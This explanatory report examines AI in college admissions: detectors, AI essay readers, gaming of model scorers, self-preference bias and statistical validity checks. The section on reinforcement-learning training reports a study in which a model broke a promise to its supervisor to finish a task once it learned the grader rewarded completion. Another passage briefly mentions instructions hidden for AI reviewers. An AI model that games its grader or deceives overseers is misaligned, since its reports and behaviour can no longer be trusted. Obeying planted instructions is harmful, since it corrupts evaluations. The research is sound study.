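Detectors are more accurate than admissions officers, but a small error rate can still harm many people. On its strict setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the policy programme's applicants from before ChatGPT. At that rate, a college that received 50,000 honestly written applications would wrongly flag 400 of them. On the loosest setting, it would wrongly flag about 3,000. Results also depend on the product. GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants in 2025 and Pangram flagged 46%, so the two disagreed about at least one applicant in ten.

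The medical school researchers trust detectors to describe an applicant pool as a whole, but advise against using them on individual applications. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities have been turning away from detectors in coursework, where a false accusation can also be serious.

The University of Pennsylvania asks applicants not to submit an essay unless they could explain "in an interview or conversation" how they arrived at it, according to Shimabukuro (2026). This allows help that applicants have understood and made their own. An interviewer could test whether they meet this standard, which a detector can't do. But interviewing each of 50,000 applicants for 15 minutes would take 12,500 hours, about a year's work for six people, and families can also pay for interview coaching.

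### Who bears the cost of suspicion?

One critic told The Nation (2024) that because a college can't enforce a ban on AI, the ban only puts honest applicants at a disadvantage. The results from the policy programme don't fully support this, since applicants with flagged essays did slightly worse than similar applicants whose essays weren't flagged. But readers also suspected many human-written essays, so some of this disadvantage fell on honest applicants.

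AI detectors may wrongly accuse some groups of applicants more often than others. A 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. Isley and colleagues checked the essays from before ChatGPT and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often. Detectors have probably improved, but a college that bought a different one would have to test it for this bias.

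Even a perfect AI detector would flag a student who used a free chatbot and pass one whose parents had paid a consultant to write the same essay. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income and first-generation college applicants, says they often teach themselves to use AI, with no one to show them what colleges accept. One student sent in drafts that sounded as if Claude had written them.

Anderson also objects that colleges rarely explain how they detect AI. Applicants are already adapting to what they imagine the method to be, although the usual reason given for secrecy is that they would game a method they knew. Anderson's students want to learn how chatbots write so that they can avoid sounding like them, which takes time and gives the college no information about how well they will do there.

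## What is different when the reader is an AI model?

Admissions officers at the policy programme gave lower marks to essays they suspected a chatbot had written. AI models tend to give such essays higher marks, and some universities now use AI models to read applications.

### Where colleges use AI readers

Until 2025, two people scored each of the four short essays in a Virginia Tech application, and a third joined them if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Now one person and one AI model score each essay, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university says the model confirms the human score, and its staff make all admission decisions.

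An AI model saves a lot of reading time. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places and struggled to keep up even with 200 readers. Each applicant writes four essays, so a second human reading of all 230,000 or so, at two minutes each, would take nearly 7,700 hours, close to the 8,000 the university expects to save. The model can read 250,000 essays in under an hour.

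The two-point limit also restricts what an applicant can gain by fooling the model. Suppose the university averages the two scores, and a person gives an essay a 7. The model's score can then raise the average to 8 at most before another person has to review the essay.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used automated scores for longer. The student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, obtained the contract for Project Essay Grade, a program that Measurement Incorporated has run for UNC since 2019 (*Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing*, 2025). The program marks essays from 1 to 4 on grammar, mechanics and complexity, so that staff can concentrate on what the applicant has to say. UNC supplied marks from its strongest evaluators to train it. Readers can override the score, and the vice provost in charge doubted that it would ever decide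 an application by itself.

UNC approved its scoring model in 2019 and was still using it in early 2025. By then many applicants had chatbots, which improve grammar and style more than anything else. Even if the model scores exactly as it did in 2019, UNC can probably learn less about an applicant from a score of 4 now.

Other universities use AI for narrower tasks. Holman (2025), in *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*, reports that NC State has AI summarise the data in an application before a person reads the essay, while North Carolina Central uses no AI in admissions. Stony Brook has been testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which could point out, for example, that an applicant was ill in her second year. Caltech asks only students who submit research projects to discuss them on video with a chatbot, and its faculty review the recordings. This takes less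 staff time than live interviews, which would take a large college thousands of hours.

Nobody knows how many colleges use AI to evaluate applicants. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions departments across the country turning to it, but some do so quietly, and the anger UNC faced from applicants and parents gives others a reason to say little. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, to find out how widely and in what ways colleges use AI to choose students and award scholarships. The committee also asked how colleges check that the results are accurate and impartial, and how well they deal with applicants' own use of AI. Its letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions,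 or are considering it, but names no colleges.

### Rehearsing against the reader

An applicant can ask a chatbot, but not an admissions officer, to mark a hundred drafts in an afternoon against whatever the college has published about its scoring.

Suppose each reader's score on a 12-point scale is the essay's quality plus a quirk, the amount by which that reader happens to like or dislike the wording. Quirks are unrelated to quality and have a standard deviation of one point. An applicant produces many equally good drafts, has a model score them all and submits the one with the highest score. The table shows how many points she gains on average.

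| Drafts scored | College uses the same model | College uses a similar model (quirks correlated at 0.5) | College uses a person with unrelated quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The drafts are equally good, so all of this gain is gaming. Virginia Tech developed its own model and outsiders can't submit drafts to it, so the middle column is the closer comparison. Under the two-point rule, a gain of 2.5 would often bring in a second person, but a gain of 1.3 usually would not. Nobody has published the correlation between a public chatbot's marks and those of a college's own model, so the sizes of these gains are only illustrative.

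### One weakness in every file

Human readers have weaknesses too, but they don't all have the same ones. If 10 of Virginia Tech's 200 readers overrate long words by two points, an applicant who pads her essay with them gains a tenth of a point on average, and may irritate the other 190 readers. If a single model has the same weakness, she gains two points every time, and a consultant who discovers this can sell the advice to all his clients. Hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in a document, where a person would not notice them, exploits the same uniformity.

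Colleges value the consistency of AI readers. UNC's vice provost said the program's scores were generally more consistent than people's, and applicants deserve scores that don't depend on who reads their file. But consistency doesn't make scores more valid, since a program that always overrates long words is also consistent.

A uniform weakness is also easier to fix. Once ETS had built its detector for nonsense essays, it could run the detector on every essay, whereas a college with 200 readers would have to persuade each of them to change a habit.

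### One model at many colleges

An applicant who meets an unsympathetic reader at one college can hope for a better one at the next. Suppose she applies to ten colleges and has a 20% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, she has an 89% chance of at least one offer. If all ten colleges rely entirely on the same model and the same standard, they all accept her or all reject her, and her chance of getting in anywhere is 20%. Applicants like her get two offers on average in both cases, but with the shared model a fifth of them get ten offers each and the rest get none.

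Real colleges use AI scores alongside much else, so any such effect would be far weaker. When colleges share a model, applicants also have more reason to game it, because one trick works at ten colleges. By Frankel and Kartik's argument, these higher stakes make the score less informative, even for a college that has changed nothing.

Colleges may not know whether they use the same AI reader as other colleges. UNC's vice provost didn't know if other universities used Measurement Incorporated, and the company's public list of clients included no university, not even UNC. Colleges that develop separate AI readers may also start from the same language model, and so end up with the same quirks. The House committee asked three questions, none of them about which companies or models colleges depend on.

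### A rule that can change overnight

A college with 200 human readers has to retrain them to change how they mark. An AI reader changes when someone edits a sentence in its instructions or when the supplier updates the model. If an update in December made a model half a point more generous, November applicants would score half a point lower than equally strong January applicants, even though nobody at the college had decided to change the marking.

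In simulated admissions, a few words in an AI model's instructions can greatly change how many applicants it admits. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small open models (versions of Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama) decide whether 60 real American colleges should admit invented applicants. At colleges that accept 30–50% of applicants, Gemma admitted 74% when the instructions gave only that range and 33% when they gave each college's exact acceptance rate. Llama rejected almost everyone until the instructions asked it to justify its decisions in a few sentences. It then admitted plausible numbers.

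### How models weigh an applicant's background

That experiment was meant mainly to test how the models treat rich and poor applicants. Nghiem and colleagues generated 30,000 profiles in which grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real applicants. The profiles contained no essays. The models made nearly five million "admit" or "reject" decisions.

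Academic performance mattered most among the applicants' own characteristics. Moving up one fifth of the performance ranking multiplied the odds of admission by 2.5 to 3.8. At the same level of performance, the models also favoured applicants from poorer families. When the instructions gave no exact acceptance rate, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 5.9, depending on the model. That would raise a 10% chance of admission to between 17% and 39%. Being the first in the family to attend college also helped. Less direct signs of income had much less effect, and attending a public high school slightly lowered the odds.

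A college might want some preference for applicants who report hardship, since holistic review is meant to consider an applicant's circumstances. Nghiem and colleagues object mainly that the models marked down strong applicants who had no hardship to report, which admissions guidelines do not recommend. The size of the preference also depended on the model and the instructions, though the college should decide it. And if a model responds so strongly to a fee waiver, families have a reason to claim one unless the college checks.

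When models had to explain their decisions, they sometimes admitted weak applicants from poor families whom they had first rejected, and rejected applicants from richer families. The paper's summary says that explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but in its statistical analysis, fee waivers and first-generation status influenced decisions less when models had to explain them. A college therefore can't assume that a model will weigh background the same way when it has to give reasons. The models were small even for their time, and these results don't show how a current model would read a complete application.

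### Models that favour machine-written text

Self-preference is an AI model's tendency to rate text it wrote above comparable text by people or other models. The fullest evidence on applications comes from hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 resumes that people in 24 occupations had written before language models were common, each with a short summary of the candidate. A model read the rest of the resume and wrote a new summary of 32 to 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries. The same model then saw the two summaries in random order, without the rest of the resume, and chose the stronger one.

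Xu and colleagues measured the bias as a gap in selection rates. A model that chooses its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human-written one 9 times has a gap of 82 percentage points. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

This gap could reflect better summaries by the models rather than bias, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and how closely the summary matched the rest of the resume. After this adjustment, the gap was 67 to 82 points for the five larger models, 28 for Mistral-7B and about 12 for the middle-sized Llama. Only the smallest Llama showed no self-preference.

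Such an adjustment can miss qualities that are hard to count, so they also recruited 18 people online to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama consistently chose their own summaries even where the participants thought the human-written one was better. This test was small, with three people for each comparison and 30 pairs per person, but it makes the bias harder to explain as good judgement.

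Many applicants only ask a chatbot to polish what they have written. When Xu and colleagues had the models revise the human summaries instead of writing new ones, the bias was generally smaller, though it still exceeded 90 points for some models.

They then simulated shortlisting. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluating model's version, and the model chose four of the ten entries. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama, entries with the evaluating model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. If the 60% is relative to entries with the human summary, they got about 2.5 of the four places. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car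 repair.

Half the entries in these simulations came from the evaluating model. As with coaching, the advantage would cancel out if every applicant had it, but in admissions some applicants use chatbots and others obey a ban on them.

### Two ways to reduce the bias

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on the three larger models. The first was an added instruction not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the resume. The second was a majority vote between each large model and the two smallest Llamas. The last column shows what would happen if the two Llamas voted by coin toss.

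| Evaluating model | Gap before, in points | With the instruction | With the panel | Two coin-tossers on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The remedies cut the bias by 17% to 71%. The paper's introduction gives 17% to 63%, which leaves out the panel's result for Llama. The instruction cost nothing but worked well only for Llama.

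The panel did better, though much of its effect could come from adding noise. If the two small models voted at random, they would both disagree with the large model, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time. That alone would halve the gap. The real panel did somewhat better than that, so the small models probably leaned slightly towards the human summaries. But a smaller gap doesn't show that the panel chose better candidates, since a reader that chose at random would have no self-preference. A college would need to check the quality of the choices separately.

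### Does the bias hold for newer models?

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures of 67 to 82 points are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in the models of late 2026. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (October 2026) supports the general finding and reports that the preference does not depend on the candidate's quality.

The name "self-preference" may be misleading, however. When Xu and colleagues had models compare summaries by two different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and Llama had little preference either way. No model clearly favoured itself over another when its choices were measured against those of the human raters.

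*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a similar result. It reanalyses a 2025 experiment on AI–AI bias by Walter Laurito and colleagues, using tables that show how often each judging model chose text by each writing model. If a model specially favoured its own writing, its figure would be higher where it was both writer and judge. The reanalysis detected no such premium, though the models did share a preference for machine-written text.

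If models favour only their own text, applicants gain by finding out which model a college uses, and a college can reduce the advantage by having models from several companies vote. If models share a preference for chatbot text, almost any chatbot will help an applicant, people who write unaided are at a disadvantage at every college that uses AI scoring, and adding another large model to the panel may not help. Xu and colleagues' panel worked because the models they added were small and had little of this preference.

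Some reported self-preference may also come from how researchers measure it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and concluded that the judging models' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average. After correcting for this uncertainty, it found that half of the reported results were no longer statistically significant. This is a good reason to distrust small gaps, such as DeepSeek-V3's 12 points against GPT-4o. Uncertainty is less likely to explain a gap of 82 points, because a model that could not decide between two summaries in random order should choose each about half the time.

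A college's AI reader may behave differently from these models, which were only told to choose the stronger summary. Virginia Tech trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, which may have taught it to score more like a person. The university says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its FAQs include no figures.

If the model overrated chatbot essays, human readers who suspected a chatbot would often mark them down. Under Virginia Tech's rule, an essay that got a 10 from the model and a 7 from a suspicious reader would go to a second person, so some of the bias would add to the university's reading time instead of changing who gets in. A smaller bias could stay within the two-point limit and not trigger a second reading.

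### The same loop inside AI training

AI developers run a much faster version of this feedback loop when they train a model by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained this way learns to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let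 it finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% after training on documents that said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the tendency was weaker on some other tasks. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that only seeks a high score does as well as one that does what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers penalise bad behaviour when they find it, the model may learn only what the grader now rewards.

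## How can an evaluator tell that its score is losing validity?

A college needs to check whether the marks given by its AI reader and its admissions staff still predict how students do once they arrive. Agreement between the two sets of marks shows only that the model can stand in for the staff.

### Why agreement with human readers is not enough

In the earlier example of the hired editor, a person and a model might agree on every essay's score before and after the editor was hired, even as the gap in graduation rates between students who scored 5 and students who scored 3 shrank by five percentage points.

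Human readers and machines both give good marks to the same machine-written essays. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 2,000 essays on two GRE topics. Professional GRE markers, who did not know that AI had written the essays, gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.67 out of 6, and e-rater gave them 5.32. E-rater's average was higher than the human markers' for all ten models. Comparing the two sets of marks would have shown ETS that difference, but not that the essays were machine-written. Virginia Tech's two-point rule has the same gap, because an essay that gets high scores from both the model and the first reader never goes to a second reader.

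Agreement with human markers can also hide large differences in how strictly models mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM on a scale from 0 to 1000. All 12 models' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. The correlations don't show this difference because they depend on the order of the essays, not on how high or low the marks are overall. A college also can't rely on a test done elsewhere. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

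### Following each entering class

The most direct check is to compare each entering class's scores with the students' later results. If gaming has spread, students with a given score will do worse than earlier students with the same score, and the gap in results between high and low scorers will shrink.

Other changes can shrink the gap. If professors start giving almost everyone an A, first-year grades will no longer separate strong students from weak ones. If the college gets better at helping students who struggle, more of its low scorers will graduate. Looking at several outcomes helps, because lenient grading would not affect a final exam that the department marks to the same standard every year.

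The check is also slow. Suppose a college enrols 500 students with a score of 5 and 500 with a 3 each year. Even if nothing had changed, the gap in graduation rates would differ by five percentage points or more between two classes about one time in seven. Comparing four classes with the four before them makes a chance difference that large very unlikely, but by then the editors will have been working for years.

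### The students a college never sees

A college has no results for the applicants it rejected, so it can only calculate how well a score predicts success among those who enrolled. Their scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation between score and success. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, though it strongly affects who becomes a professional.

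*Correcting Correlations When Predicting Success in College* (Saupe and Eimers, 2011) illustrates how much smaller a study's sample can be than the applicant pool. About 14,500 people applied to one research university for autumn 2008. It admitted 12,300, and 5,800 enrolled. After the researchers left out part-time students, those from the bottom half of their high school class and those with incomplete records, 3,668 remained.

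The standard correction estimates the correlation in the full pool from the correlation among admitted students:

R = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, R is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by that among admitted students. If r is 0.30 and u is 2, R is 0.60 / √1.27, or about 0.53. Saupe and Eimers cite a study of 41 colleges in which the correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades rose from 0.35 to 0.47 after correction.

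The same formula, applied in reverse, shows how selectivity alone can make a score look less valid. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the true correlation in the full pool is 0.53, and that the college admits the top scorers.

| Share of applicants admitted | Spread in the pool compared with the spread among those admitted | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The same | 0.53 |
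| Top 50% | 1.7 times as wide | 0.35 |
| Top 25% | 2.0 times as wide | 0.30 |
| Top 10% | 2.4 times as wide | 0.25 |
| Top 5% | 2.7 times as wide | 0.23 |

If a college went from admitting a quarter of its applicants to admitting a tenth, its correlation would drop from 0.30 to 0.25 even if nobody had gamed anything, because the admitted students would span a narrower range. The college should therefore correct for this narrowing before it compares correlations from year to year. A narrowed range may also be why high school grades added so little to the predictions at Dartmouth.

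### When the correction fails

Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* sets out the two conditions the formula depends on. One is that an extra point on the score brings the same average gain in results everywhere on the scale, and that results scatter equally widely around their average at every score. A college can check this among its own students but has to assume it for the applicants it rejected. If gaming is common just below the cutoff and rare above it, the condition fails among the rejected applicants, whose results the college can't see.

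The other condition is that the college selected on this score alone, which a college that uses holistic review never does. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a case that breaks this condition. They created 1,000 applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone who got in with poor grades needed an excellent test score. The weaker grades of students with good test scores partly hid the benefit of those scores. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted.

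The simple formula undercorrected even after Zimmermann and colleagues removed the effect of grades from the test scores. Its estimate was on average 0.07 too low when the simulated college admitted 30% of applicants, and 0.14 too low when it admitted 10%. Three more elaborate methods came within 0.03 of the true value. But those methods need a record of whatever the college selected on, and colleges seldom record an admissions reader's impression of an essay in a usable form.

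Another method, Case IV, does not need that record. *Revisiting Case IV* objects that the method has to assume, with no way to test it, that the unrecorded part of the selection is unrelated to performance once the score is taken into account. For a college, that would mean assuming that its readers' judgement adds nothing to the test's prediction of performance.

A correction is easiest to trust when somebody has checked it against the missing results. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of learner drivers in which people who had failed the theory test took the practical test anyway, and one of the elaborate methods estimated the true correlation well. Colleges almost never have such data, since a rejected applicant's results at another college come from different courses and different graders.

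### A fixed rule and a changing pool

Some colleges train models on their past decisions to sort new applications. Such a model can become inaccurate when the applicants change, even if the college's rule stays the same. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, tested this with 199 New York City high-school programmes and about 58,000 students in each of 2021 and 2022. Most of the city's programmes follow published rules, so the researchers could apply the same rules to both years' applicants in a simulator. They trained a model for each programme on the 2021 decisions, then tested it on pools in which 2022 applicants gradually replaced those from 2021.

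Accuracy fell as the applicant pool moved away from the training year, even for the 2021 applicants whose decisions the models had learned from. Places are limited, so a student who would get in against one set of rivals may be rejected against another. Accuracy stayed roughly constant under artificial rules that set no limit on places.

Accuracy fell by different amounts depending on the programme's admission rule. If a programme ranks everyone on one list, a strong new applicant always takes the place of the lowest-ranked person admitted. A model that ranks applicants and takes the top ones can reproduce this, and accuracy barely fell in these programmes. Other programmes keep separate lists for students with low, medium and high grades, so who loses a place depends on which list the newcomer joins. No single ranking can reproduce that, and accuracy fell further. A college that wants engineers,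 violinists and students from every state is more like the programmes with separate lists.

The New York models predicted who would get in, and the study has no data on how students did afterwards. It is still a reason not to read too much into disagreement, because a model trained on last year's decisions may disagree more with the staff this year even if nobody has gamed the score and the staff have not changed their minds. Chance in the training data can also affect which applicants a model ranks highly. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) retrained a ranking model on random resamples of one selective institution's applications, and at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%.

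### Rescoring an anchor set

If average essay marks rise by half a point, either the essays or the marking may have changed. An evaluator can distinguish the two by regularly rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of already judged work. Because the essays in it never change, only a change in the evaluator can systematically move their scores, as Li (2026) proves in *Who Drifted*.

Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average ENEM mark by 133 points for the same essays. A college that switched between two seasons would have thought its applicants had become much worse writers. Rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes he studied at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Averages can also understate the effect of a version change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports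 that moving from one version of a Mistral model to the next replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and that the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score.

Checking too often causes false alarms. Li simulated a common practice in which a company repeats a significance test after every new score and raises an alarm at the first positive result. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A college can avoid this by rescoring on a few fixed dates or by using a test designed for continuous checking.

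When applicants game the evaluator, new applicants' scores rise while the anchor essays' scores stay the same. But the same pattern appears when schools teach writing better, when a recruiting drive attracts stronger applicants, or when the college sets an easier question. An anchor set can also be too old to reveal a change in the evaluator. If all its essays date from before ChatGPT, it won't show that an update has made the model give chatbot prose higher scores, so the college needs to include some recent essays with human marks.

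### Scores that pile up above a cutoff

People who raise their scores to get past a cutoff usually stop once they are past it, which leaves too many scores just above the cutoff and too few just below. In the example with 300 places where everyone could buy up to 20 points, 200 applicants scored exactly 90 and nobody scored between 70 and 90. If the account of Clemson's caps on class size is right, its records would have shown unusually many classes of 18 or 19 students and very few of 20.

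A pile-up of scores just above a cutoff shows that people are responding to the cutoff, but not whether they are gaming it. Students who study until they reach the cutoff and then stop produce the same pattern. So do students who, facing a cutoff of 1200 on the SAT, retake the test after scoring 1190 but not after scoring 1200. Teachers may also round a borderline grade up out of kindness. To distinguish gaming from these other causes, the college would have to follow the people just above the cutoff and see whether they do as well as students with that score used to.

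Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale, as happens when grades inflate. Dong and colleagues found that most of the New York students had the highest possible grade in 2022. Models trained on 2021 decisions failed badly for programmes that selected on grades. The researchers blame grade inflation, for which the students were hardly responsible, but a college looking only at transcripts would have lost the same information if all the students had cheated.

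### Checking what people report against records

Honest mistakes should sometimes help and sometimes hurt whoever reports the data, so discrepancies that nearly all help are suspicious. Thaddeus found this pattern when he compared Columbia's figures with other sources. A college that lets applicants type in their own grades can check for it by comparing those grades with their final transcripts.

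The innocent explanation is usually a difference in definition. Many high schools calculate both a plain average and a weighted one, which gives extra credit for advanced courses. If a form doesn't specify which to enter, most applicants will probably enter the higher one, so every discrepancy will favour them. An evaluator can resolve most such cases by checking whether the gap disappears when both sides use the same definition.

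Records can also reveal changes that surveys miss. Large surveys of high school students have found little or no rise in admitted cheating since ChatGPT came out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme sold by McGraw Hill, which employs most of the researchers. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students had to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, showed no detectable change.

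The students who answered the surveys may not have lied, since many may not count asking a chatbot as cheating. A fall in time doesn't prove that students used one, because they might have become quicker at word problems. The researchers tested that explanation by looking at students who worked under supervision.

### Comparing supervised and unsupervised work

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which mathematics course a new student should take. Some students take it under supervision and others take it alone. After ChatGPT's release, response times on word problems fell only among students working alone, so a general increase in speed is unlikely to explain the drop. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it, though the estimate of the fall is uncertain (2% to 44%). A college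 that relied on the unsupervised results would have thought its entrants were getting better at word problems when they were probably getting worse.

As more people game an unsupervised assessment, its scores typically rise above supervised ones, and the two stop ranking people in the same order. The change in order is better evidence than the gap in averages, because a gap can have other causes. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, set a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. The 59 students who completed the course averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, and Serrano blamed AI. Others pointed out that the final may have been harder, that exam halls make people nervous, and that scores near 100 have little room to rise.

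Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, simulated classes in which those explanations were true. Average scores could fall a long way, but students who did better on one examination still tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7. In Serrano's class the correlation was 0.06. An earlier study of 18 courses, from before chatbots were widely available, found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised results.

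Even so, Topaz and Bahl do not conclude that the students cheated. A final that tested largely different material would also have broken the link between midterm and final scores. The scores also cannot show how many students used AI, or which ones. A university can use their method to detect that a midterm has stopped measuring what the final measures, which justifies changing the examination but not punishing anyone.

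One course in one term is also weak evidence, so it helps to track the relationship over time. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) treats a falling correlation between homework and examination marks as a sign that homework no longer shows understanding. *Argus* (2026) scored one course's homework for signs of AI use, semester by semester. Students whose homework showed the fewest signs averaged 73.6% in examinations, and the next group averaged 68.7%. Weaker students may be more likely to use a chatbot, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbot made them weaker.

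An admissions office could make the same comparison between essay marks and SAT reading and writing scores. If the correlation had fallen since 2022, chatbots might be the cause, but so might test-optional policies, which took hold only shortly before. Applicants with low scores increasingly withhold them, which narrows the range of scores the college sees and lowers the correlation even if every applicant writes her essay alone. The simple correction would not fully fix this, because applicants consider their grades as well as their scores when deciding whether to submit.

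## Which designs keep a score useful when people adapt to it?

When a college finds that its essay marks predict less than they used to, the simplest response is to give them less weight.

### Giving a manipulable score less weight

In the earlier example of a college that multiplies a score by a weight, yearly refitting settled at a weight of 0.68, although 0.59 gave about 9% less error. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* explains why a weight a little below the refitted one does better. The refitted weight makes the best use of the scores the college receives, so a small cut loses almost no information. But the cut also makes applicants game less, which improves the scores. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is at least about 79% of the refitted one, however easy the score is to manipulate.

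Keeping the weight low is hard. Applicants who expect a weight of 0.59 game the score less, so the best weight for their scores is 0.74. If the college switched to 0.74 after that year's applications arrived, its error would fall by another 11%. But the next applicants would expect 0.74 and game more, and the error would rise to 28% above its level at 0.59. The college therefore has to commit to the lower weight before anyone applies, for example by publishing the weights and not changing them, whatever the data later suggest.

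A single college may gain nothing by cutting the weight it puts on test scores. Students prepare for the SAT because many colleges use it, so a college that cuts the weight alone faces the same inflated scores as its rivals and uses them less well. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene or that colleges could act together. Their advice to cut the weight can also reverse if a college cares enough about applicants' ability to game the test, as it might if willingness to prepare predicts graduation.

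Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, describes another way to commit. Suppose one office sees each applicant's grades, test scores and activities, and passes a single number to the people who decide. The office gives some items less weight than they deserve, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, so that the number is right on average. The deciders would like to undo this, but they can't tell from one number which items produced it. Ball proves that they generally decide more accurately this way than if they saw everything. Under his assumptions, the office should cut weight most on items that some people can inflate much more than others and, less obviously, on items that would be most informative if nobody inflated them. This wouldn't work with holistic review, because its readers see the whole file.

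*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field test of underweighting with 1,557 people in Nairobi. The researchers built a phone app that imitated Kenyan lending apps, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. They first paid people to change one habit at a time, to learn how easily each could be changed. People found texts easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changing these habits 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

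They then built rules that gave less weight to easily changed habits, and offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% and of the adjusted rules by about 8%. People had far less at stake than a college place, and phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the rules had little predictive information to preserve. A college could copy the first step by paying a few hundred of its own students to inflate an essay mark and measuring how much it rose.

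If essays count for less, applicants will work harder on whatever counts for more, such as grades. The lower weight also hurts an honest applicant whose essay is her best evidence, just as U.S. News hurt colleges with truly small classes when it dropped class size from its rankings.

### Supervised work and random checks

A college has less reason to discount evidence it can verify, and supervision is the most direct way to verify it. An applicant who writes in an exam hall can't consult a chatbot or a paid editor, and the ALEKS placement tests showed how much difference that can make. But supervision doesn't stop applicants from being coached for the task. It also requires halls, staff and travel, and the travel is hardest on applicants who live far from a test centre.

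Checking a random sample is cheaper. Suppose cheating gains an applicant G if nobody detects it and loses her F if somebody does, both compared with applying honestly. If the chance of detection is p, cheating gains her (1 − p)G − pF on average. That is negative when

p > G / (G + F)

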